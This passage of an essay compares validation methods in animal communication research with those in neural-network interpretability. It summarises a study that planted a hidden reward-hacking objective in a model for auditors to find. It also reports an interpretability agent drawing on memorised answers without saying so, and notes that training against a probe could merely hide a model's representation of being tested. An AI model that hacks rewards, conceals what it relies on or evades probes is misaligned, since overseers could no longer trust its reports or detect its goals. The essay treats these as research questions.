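A habituation experiment could directly test whether whales hear the difference between a- and i-codas. Researchers could edit one recorded coda into an a-version and an i-version with identical timing and loudness, play one until the whales stopped reacting, and then see whether they responded to the other. Since the playbacks off Chile drew few consistent responses, the researchers would also need a positive control, a sound whales are known to react to, before they could interpret a lack of response.

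### Networks with known circuits

Interpretability researchers, unlike biologists, can build the system they use for calibration. Tracr, released in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. A researcher might write a program that counts how often a letter occurs, compile it, and check whether an interpretability method recovers the steps. The network does exactly what the program specifies, but its weights look little like those of a trained network. InterpBench, from 2024, addresses this by training networks to follow a specified circuit.

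The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, standardised the tasks of finding a circuit and finding where activations store a particular variable. In its first results, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons for locating variables. A method trained with labels for the variable did best.

Researchers can also use known circuits to check whether they are scoring proposed circuits well. The usual score is *faithfulness*. To compute it, researchers keep the connections in a proposed circuit, replace the signals on all the others, and measure how closely the output matches the full network's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how often the worse of two equally large circuits gets the better faithfulness score. They judged a circuit by how often it gave the same answer as the full network on new prompts,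 except in one task, where they counted correct answers.

The study used ten networks from InterpBench and four tasks in ordinary language models for which researchers had published a circuit. Four automatic methods generated candidate circuits for each. The table shows how often the worse circuit in a pair scored higher on faithfulness.

| What replaced the other signals | InterpBench networks | Ordinary language models |
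|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average activations | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

A researcher who calibrated the score only on InterpBench would have expected about half as many errors with the first two replacements as occurred in ordinary models. The two sets differ in their tasks and candidate circuits as well as in how the networks were made, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap. Even so, it suggests that an error rate measured on one kind of network may not hold for another.

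Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced signals. The circuit's components normally receive input from the rest of the network, and the test changes that input. In 96 of 100 cases of persistent error, they found a set of original signals that reversed the incorrect preference when restored. The sets they tried ranged from about 5% to 80% of the available groups of signals, and the smallest size was enough in 60 cases. They confirmed each reversal on new prompts, so the results are unlikely to be lucky fits. It would also be useful to know how often the same search can reverse a correct preference.

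Judging circuits by how often they match the full network's answers can favour other circuits over the correct one. In nine of the ten InterpBench networks, circuits from one automatic method matched the full network's answers more often, on average, than the known circuit did. In one network, for example, the known circuit matched 97.8% of answers and the automatic method's circuits matched 100%. A researcher who chose by behaviour alone would have preferred those circuits to the one that the network was trained to follow. A correct circuit should match the network's answers well, but a circuit that does so may still be incorrect.

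### Models with a hidden objective

Safety researchers may want to know about more than individual circuits, such as whether a model has a goal that its developers did not intend. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model such a goal. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as supposedly giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws.

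Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it using methods that included sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team could use the model but had no access to its internals or training data, and did not find it.

This test is closer to practical use than recovering a letter-counting program, because the auditors did not know what kind of answer to look for. But all four teams examined the same model, much as 60 birds might hear the same recording, so their success may depend on a peculiarity of that model. The training data also included the invented documents describing the flaws, so searching it could lead an auditor towards the answer. If a goal emerged by accident, the data might contain no such description.

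A stricter version would include models with no hidden objective. Suppose auditors examine ten models with a planted objective and ten without. They find the right objective in eight of the first ten, but also report a hidden objective in five of the others. Testing only the first ten would show the 80% success rate but not the 50% false alarm rate.

### Interpreters that have read the answer

Published circuit analyses can serve as an answer key for testing automated interpreters, but the interpreters may have been trained on those analyses. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from the language model Claude Opus 4.1. For each component of a circuit, the agent formed hypotheses, ran experiments such as activation patching, and wrote a description. Another language model compared the descriptions with those in six published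 analyses.

The agent seemed competitive with human experts. But when the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for the "Mary and John" task, it listed the components from memory, with their layers and positions. It could also guess a plausible mechanism for another task without running an experiment.

The leak was hard to see in the agent's work. Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and made mistakes in its descriptions. Someone who read only those descriptions could easily have concluded that the agent had worked everything out from the experiments.

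To find out how much the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with scrambled ones:

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{real result}+\alpha\times\text{scrambled result}$$

Accuracy changed little until $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7 and then fell sharply. Memory alone can't explain the performance, because if Claude had relied only on memory, scrambling the results would not have lowered its accuracy. But Claude might have used the results mainly to recognise which published role a component played, and scrambling them would then cause the same drop.

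Renumbering the components would be an easy further check, since researchers can reorder the attention heads within a layer without changing what the network computes. An agent that remembers the role of "head 9 in layer 9" would then describe the wrong head, while one that relies on its experiments should do as well as before. The agent could still recognise the task itself, so a new task with an unpublished answer would be better.

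The answer key was also imperfect. A published analysis had called one component a "previous-token head", meaning it attends mainly to the preceding piece of text. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the preceding piece received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the component differently would have lost marks, perhaps unfairly.

As an alternative, they tested whether components that the agent had grouped together could replace each other. They swapped parts of two attention heads' weights and measured the change in the network's predictions, much as an interchange intervention swaps activations. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads in the same group are more interchangeable. In the "Mary and John" task, random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the experts' groups scored 0.21.

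This test needs no answer key, so an agent can't raise its score directly by repeating a memorised description. But the test checks only how the agent groups the heads, so a correct grouping would get the same score even if every description were wrong.

### From planted answers to natural ones

Calibration results transfer only if the decoder makes similar mistakes on the new system. A planted mechanism may be easier to find because it is simpler than a natural one or more separate from the rest of the network. If researchers know which conditions matter, they can estimate the effect. Let $a_k$ be the decoder's accuracy on cases of type $k$, and $p_k$ the share of such cases in a system. The overall accuracy is

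$$A=\sum_k p_k\,a_k$$

Suppose a decoder labels 95% of isolated features correctly but only 50% of features that overlap with others. If 90% of the features in the calibration network are isolated, the decoder's accuracy there is $0.9\times 0.95+0.1\times 0.5=90.5\%$. If only 20% of the features in a natural network are isolated, the same decoder's accuracy falls to $0.2\times 0.95+0.8\times 0.5=59\%$, solely because more of the features overlap.

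In practice, nobody knows the mixture in a large language model, and there may be types of case that no calibration network contains. Researchers can reduce the problem by making the calibration system resemble the target in the ways most likely to affect the decoder. The studies of whales and networks suggest several requirements:

- Some systems should contain no planted answer, but should otherwise have had the same training. Cordivari's artificial whales show how this can expose a biased method.
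- The planted mechanism should develop through ordinary training where possible, alongside many other abilities. It should sometimes share components with them or have backups, as the name-copying components in GPT-2 small do.
- Planted answers should range from obvious to faint. A decoder that finds a goal affecting every reply may miss one that affects one reply in a thousand.
- There should be many independently trained systems, not just many tests of one.
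- The answers should be new and unpublished, and neither the people nor the language models doing the interpreting should know them.
- The set should include pairs of systems that behave alike for different reasons.

The last requirement matters most for labels such as "this model suspects a test". Researchers could train one model to add a safety warning whenever a prompt is formatted like an exam, and another to add one whenever the circumstances suggest an evaluation, whatever the format. Both would add warnings on ordinary exam-style evaluations. A decoder that labelled both as "suspects a test" would be wrong about the first model, and the researchers would know this because they had trained that model to respond to formatting.

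Researchers can also test whether a decoder's accuracy transfers in stages, first on compiled programs, then on networks trained around a circuit, and then on models with a planted objective. If accuracy fell from 95% to 80% to 60% across these stages, 95% would be a poor estimate of the decoder's accuracy on a natural model, and even 60% might be too high.

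## From response to meaning

If a decoder has passed the tests described so far, we can say fairly safely that vervets tend to give the eagle alarm when an eagle is near, and that vervets that hear it look up or take cover even when no eagle is there. Saying that the call means "eagle" is a stronger claim. Biologists have argued about whether it is justified since the vervet playbacks, and philosophers have recently taken up a similar question about neural networks.

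### Functional reference

In the early 1990s, some biologists began to describe such calls as *functionally referential*. Wheeler and Fischer (2012) explain in *Functionally referential signals* that the word "functionally" kept the description neutral about what happens in the animals' minds. The claim is that a leopard alarm works as if it referred to leopards. Donaldson et al. (2007) note in *The evolution of functionally referential meaning in a structured world* that it may not refer to them as the word "leopard" does.

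Macedonia and Evans set out two criteria in 1993. Scarantino and Clay (2014), in *Contextually variable signals can be functionally referential*, restate them roughly as follows:

- *Production:* animals reliably give the signal in response to one kind of event, and seldom or never otherwise.
- *Perception:* the signal reliably makes receivers respond in a way that suits the event, even without the event or any other clue to it.

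The kind of event can be as broad as "birds of prey" or as narrow as "African crowned eagles". Classifiers trained on context provide evidence about the production criterion, and playback about the perception criterion.

Few calls strictly meet both criteria. Scarantino and Clay list species that give their ground-predator alarms in response to falling trees, harmless animals and other members of their own species. Even vervets often give alarms when the relevant predator is absent, and a fair number did not respond suitably in the original playbacks.

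Scarantino and Clay argue that a weak correlation between call and predator needn't count against reference, because false alarms cost listeners little. In symbols, let $p$ be the probability of an eagle given the call, $L$ the loss from ignoring a real eagle, and $c$ the cost of taking cover. Taking cover pays when

$$p>\frac{c}{L}$$

If being caught is 500 times as bad for a monkey as dashing into a bush, monkeys should respond to a call even if it is right only once in a hundred times.

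### Influence without information

Rendall, Owren and Ryan rejected the whole approach in 2009. According to Scarantino (2010), they called the question of what information signals convey "ill-posed". Scarantino agreed with part of their criticism but not with their proposal to abandon information altogether.

The same three researchers gave a fuller argument in *Redefining animal signaling* (Owren, Rendall and Ryan, 2010). In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, one event carries information about another if the two are correlated. Biologists often cite that theory but treat information as content that a sender puts into a call and a receiver extracts, and a correlation doesn't show that a call has such content. Owren and colleagues also find the usual definition of a signal circular, because researchers assume that a behaviour is a signal, define signals as transmitting information, and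 conclude that the behaviour transmits information. They would instead define a signal by its influence on the animal that perceives it.

Wheeler and Fischer describe how influence alone might produce the vervets' behaviour. A harsh, sudden call startles a young monkey, and an eagle then appears. After this happens several times, the call alone brings on the fear that the eagle caused, and the monkey runs for a bush without thinking of an eagle. Some evidence fits this account. Infant squirrel monkeys raised in isolation shied away from alarm calls they had never heard, but explored the source of other unfamiliar sounds. Infant vervets startle at every type of alarm, and may respond to an eagle alarm by running up a tree, where eagles hunt well. They acquire the adult responses over several months.

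Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues (2010) replied in *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication*. Their main argument is evolutionary. If frogs retreated whenever a rival croaked at a low pitch, but pitch carried no information about the rival's strength, frogs that ignored pitch would do better and the response would disappear. They also argue that the sound of a call doesn't determine the response. Chickens' food calls and ground-predator alarms sound similar, yet chickens respond to them very differently. Some songbirds switch between songs faster as they become more aggressive and others switch more slowly, so fast switching has no built-in effect on listeners.

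These replies are convincing against the view that sounds control listeners through their acoustic qualities. They are less effective against conditioning, because animals can learn different responses to similar sounds. Wheeler and Fischer favour the informational account but concede that no experiment has clearly decided between the two. A decoder's label "eagle" is correct on both accounts if it only summarises when monkeys give the call and what listeners then do. Playback hasn't established the stronger reading, that listeners picture an eagle.

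### What listeners add

Wheeler and Fischer raise a different objection, that functional reference directs attention to the wrong calls. Female baboons scream in many kinds of trouble, so their screams fail the production criterion. In a playback study by Ryne Palombit and colleagues, males mostly ignored the screams of females they had no bond with. They responded more strongly to a female "friend", but only while she had a dependent infant, and most strongly when the researchers added the threat calls of a male likely to kill infants. The scream alone indicates distress, and the males seem to have inferred the threat to the infant from context. Wheeler and Fischer therefore proposed replacing the term "functionally referential" with "context-specific signals".

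Scarantino and Clay instead include context in the definition. They say a signal refers to an event in a given context if the two are correlated in that context, and if the signal and context without the event reliably produce a response that suits the event. For example, putty-nosed monkeys look up, as if for an eagle, when they hear a series of "hacks", but not if they heard a tree fall first. The hacks therefore refer to eagles only in some contexts.

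Correlation alone cannot show what a call refers to. A vervet's snake alarm correlates with snakes, but probably more strongly with the caller's fear. Listeners respond by standing up and scanning the ground, which makes more sense as a response to a snake than to a frightened companion.

Wheeler and Fischer think that the male baboons that did nothing also inferred a threat to the infant but had no reason to care. Scarantino and Clay reply that nothing in the males' behaviour shows this. They count only responses as evidence of reference and accept that they will miss some cases. This rule is safer for validating a decoder, provided that researchers record cases without a response as "not established" rather than "no meaning".

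### A false alarm over bananas

All these accounts face a hard case when an animal gives a call without its usual cause and benefits from it. Wheeler (2009), in *Monkeys crying wolf?*, hung platforms holding banana pieces in an Argentine forest and watched wild tufted capuchin monkeys feed. Capuchins give "hiccup" calls in response to wild cats and snakes. Wheeler counted a burst of hiccups as a false alarm only if no threat was visible, no other animal had just attacked the caller or given an alarm, and the caller showed no other sign of fear.

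Low-ranking monkeys gave 24 of the 25 false alarms. The caller was within two metres of a platform in 20 cases, almost twice as often as expected from where the callers spent their time. Ten of the calls made at least one other monkey flee, and in seven of those cases the caller probably got more food as a result.

*Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) later tested whether listeners could hear the difference between false alarms and alarms given to predators. Away from contested food, monkeys reacted to 11 of 12 playbacks of false alarms and to 10 of 12 playbacks of alarms given to predators, mostly simulated ones. Once the analysis allowed for differences between callers, a classifier did no better than chance at identifying the context of a call. At the platforms, however, monkeys had ignored about 70% of hiccups.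 They seem to have ignored those calls because of the situation rather than the sound. The evidence is limited because there were only 12 trials of each type and the researchers ran the two types several years apart.

The hiccup fails the production criterion at the platforms. Of 60 rapid bursts by the monkeys Wheeler was following, four were reactions to possible threats, 15 were reactions to other monkeys' alarms, 16 followed aggression, and the rest were the false alarms. A decoder trained only on these recordings might well label the call "trouble over food". Under the production criterion, every false alarm is evidence against the claim that the call refers to predators. This seems backwards, because the trick works only if listeners treat the call as a predator alarm.

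The influence account easily explains what the caller gains. To explain why listeners flee instead of coming closer, its proponents must add that hiccups have often coincided with predators in the past. Opponents of the account call this correlation "information".

Scarantino and Clay's definition works well when the call is made away from food, but it has a weakness at the platforms. If "near contested bananas" is part of the context, a researcher could say that hiccups there don't refer to predators at all, and so aren't false alarms. Researchers could explain away any error like this if they were free to divide contexts finely enough.

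The capuchins' behaviour counts against that move. Near the bananas they responded less often, but those that did respond still behaved as if a predator were present. The formula explains why. At a platform, fleeing means losing food, so $c$ is higher, and the call is less likely to be true, so $p$ is lower. For looking around, $c$ stays low, so monkeys should flee less often but look around about as much as before. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt report this pattern from earlier observations.

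None of this shows that the caller intends to deceive. Wheeler notes that the caller may have learned that hiccuping brings food, or that low-ranking monkeys may hiccup because competition stresses them. If the call meant "I am stressed", it might be true every time. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* leaves open a similar possibility for another species, whose "chuck" may be a general alert or a distress call. For capuchins, the listeners' escape reactions favour the meaning "predator" over "I am stressed".

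### A feature that is active by mistake

Under the production criterion, false alarms count as evidence against reference, whereas Harding requires that a representation be capable of error. Harding's test for misrepresentation starts with an input the network gets wrong. The researcher edits the activation to indicate the property's true value, changing nothing else. If the output improves, the original activation misrepresented the property.

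Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins. Let $h$ be the original activation, $h'$ the edited one, $g$ a probe for the property and $p$ the true answer, written as probabilities. For every successful probe that might plausibly resemble the way the later layers read the activation, the edit must satisfy

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,g(h')\big)<D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,g(h)\big)$$

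where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Probes for all other properties should give almost the same answers as before.

Suppose Harding's model gives "John danced waltzes across the room" a 20% chance of being grammatical, and editing the activation for "waltzes" from "verb" towards "noun" raises this to 70%. That fits the explanation that the model had treated "waltzes" as a verb, but the edit might simply push the model towards answering "grammatical". A useful control would be to make the same edit in "John waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" is a verb. If the explanation is right, the edit should lower the chance the model gives this sentence of being grammatical.

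*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a simpler case. A small network compares pairs of faces, and part of it tracks whether the two faces show the same expression. When that part responds to two different expressions as if they were the same, the network gives the wrong label, and the misrepresentation helps explain the error.

Both examples assume we know which property the activation represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses this difficulty, which philosophers call the *disjunction problem*. The same activation may be an error under one label and correct under another, as with the call that could mean "leopard" or "possible danger in the undergrowth".

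The label "this model suspects a test" has the same problem. Suppose a student pastes in a multiple-choice homework question, the feature becomes active, and the model adds a safety warning that it normally adds only in evaluations. Turning the feature down removes the warning. The output is wrong in the same way on two readings of the feature. If the feature represents suspicion of a test, it misrepresented the homework question, and the researcher corrected that by turning it down. If it represents exam formatting, it was active correctly, and later layers made the mistake by treating exam formatting as a reason for a warning.

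*Use and usability* (2026) argues that calling something a misrepresentation requires an assumption about the system's task or about the format in which it can use information. One influential theory in philosophy uses history to determine the task. It holds that a state represents whatever it had to track for its past use to succeed. Taking cover at an eagle alarm has helped when there was an eagle, so the call is false when there is none. *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that although language models did not evolve, functions need not come from biological evolution.

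Researchers could turn this idea into a test, though none of these papers does so. The benefit of a feature on an input $x$ is

$$b(x)=L_{\text{off}}(x)-L_{\text{on}}(x)$$

where $L$ is the loss, the error that training reduces, with the feature switched off or left on. Researchers could measure $b$ on training examples that were tests without exam formatting and on others that had exam formatting but were not tests. If the feature helped on the disguised tests and did harm on the homework questions, "suspects a test" would be the better label. The opposite result would favour "exam formatting".

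Some philosophers doubt that the possibility of error belongs in the definition of representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls Harding's misrepresentation condition redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* also drops the condition, and it objects to tying representation to a single task because the resulting claims are less general and explain less. Errors are useful for validation whichever definition is right, as with the misdirected honeybees.

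### Where networks are easier to study

Researchers can copy a network and rerun it. Patching benefits most from this, and the misrepresentation test depends on it. Researchers can repeat the run that went wrong and change only the suspect activation, whereas Wheeler could not replay a moment at the platform with a listener that knew there was no snake.

Researchers can also record everything a network computes. When a male baboon ignores a scream, nobody can tell whether he inferred a threat. In a network, researchers can check whether later layers computed something from an activation even though the output stayed the same. This strengthens tests of whether a receiver uses a signal, which is called positive listening in the work on communicating agents. But with so many activations to search, chance findings are more likely, so random-network controls matter more. Harding also points out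 that researchers can learn very little about how a network handles higher-level properties from a complete account of its arithmetic.

If developers release the training data, researchers can also examine what the network was trained on. They could count how often exam formatting coincided with real tests, and choose new prompts that separate the two. This makes evidence from context stronger than it is in animal studies, because no biologist has a full record of what a monkey has heard and seen. The training objective is written down too, which, as Harding notes, makes it easier to say what task a network's states serve. But modern models are trained in several stages with different objectives, so it may be unclear which one gave a feature its role.

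### Where animals are easier to study

The receiver of an animal signal is a separate individual from the sender, so biologists can play a vervet's call to a different troop, or a Campbell's monkey's alarm to Diana monkeys. In a neural network, the part that uses an activation belongs to the same system as the part that produced it. The two were trained together, and the researcher decides where to divide them. This weakens any test that relies on an independent receiver, and a probe can't substitute for one. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) asks whether a thermometer represents temperature in itself or only for someone who reads it, and the same question applies to an activation that only a probe reads.

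Biologists can also watch animals use signals in the wild. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who consider fieldwork primary because it shows what animals do and so sets the problem for experiments. Eagles attack from above, so biologists knew independently that looking up was a suitable response. A later layer in a network has no predators or food that would help researchers judge its response. If a researcher calls the response suitable only because it matches the proposed label, the argument is circular.

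This problem weakens steering experiments with loose predictions, but it has little effect on experiments with exact predictions, such as those about line breaks, because the length of the line determines the right response. The closest equivalent to fieldwork is recording a model's activations during ordinary use instead of on test prompts.

One activation may also mix many concepts. Animal calls can carry several kinds of information too, as the fruit bats' did, so the difference is one of degree. Harding imagines a model filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". A researcher removes information about singular and plural, and the model no longer prefers "waves" to "wave". The researcher concludes that the model was using that information. But the edit may also have disrupted the model's analysis of the sentence's structure, which could have caused the same failure. Mixing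 therefore weakens the evidence from experiments that remove or replace whole activations, and makes it more important to check that an edit doesn't change the results of probes for other properties.

Finally, animal signals evolved between individuals whose interests partly conflict. According to *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, pied babblers gain protection by listening to drongos' alarms, but drongos also give false alarms to steal the babblers' food. In *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021), breeding Siberian jays fled sooner and stayed away longer after warning calls from former group members than after those from neighbours or strangers. Neighbours sometimes give false warnings to get at food. A weak response to playback may therefore mean that the listener understood the call but did not believe it.

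The layers of a network normally share one training objective, so training does not reward an earlier layer for misleading a later one. This makes a failed patch easier to interpret, because the later layers are unlikely to have learned to ignore misleading signals. But it also removes part of the support for probes, because Seyfarth and colleagues' evolutionary argument does not apply to layers that share an objective. As with the messages that the communicating agents ignored, training puts little pressure on the network to remove an activation that no later layer uses.

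Conflicting interests could return if developers used a probe in training. Suppose they penalised a model whenever a probe detected that the model represented its input as a likely test. Training might then make the model less likely to represent inputs this way, or it might only change the activations so that the probe no longer detected the representation. The probe's earlier validation would not distinguish these outcomes, so researchers would have to validate it again on the newly trained model.
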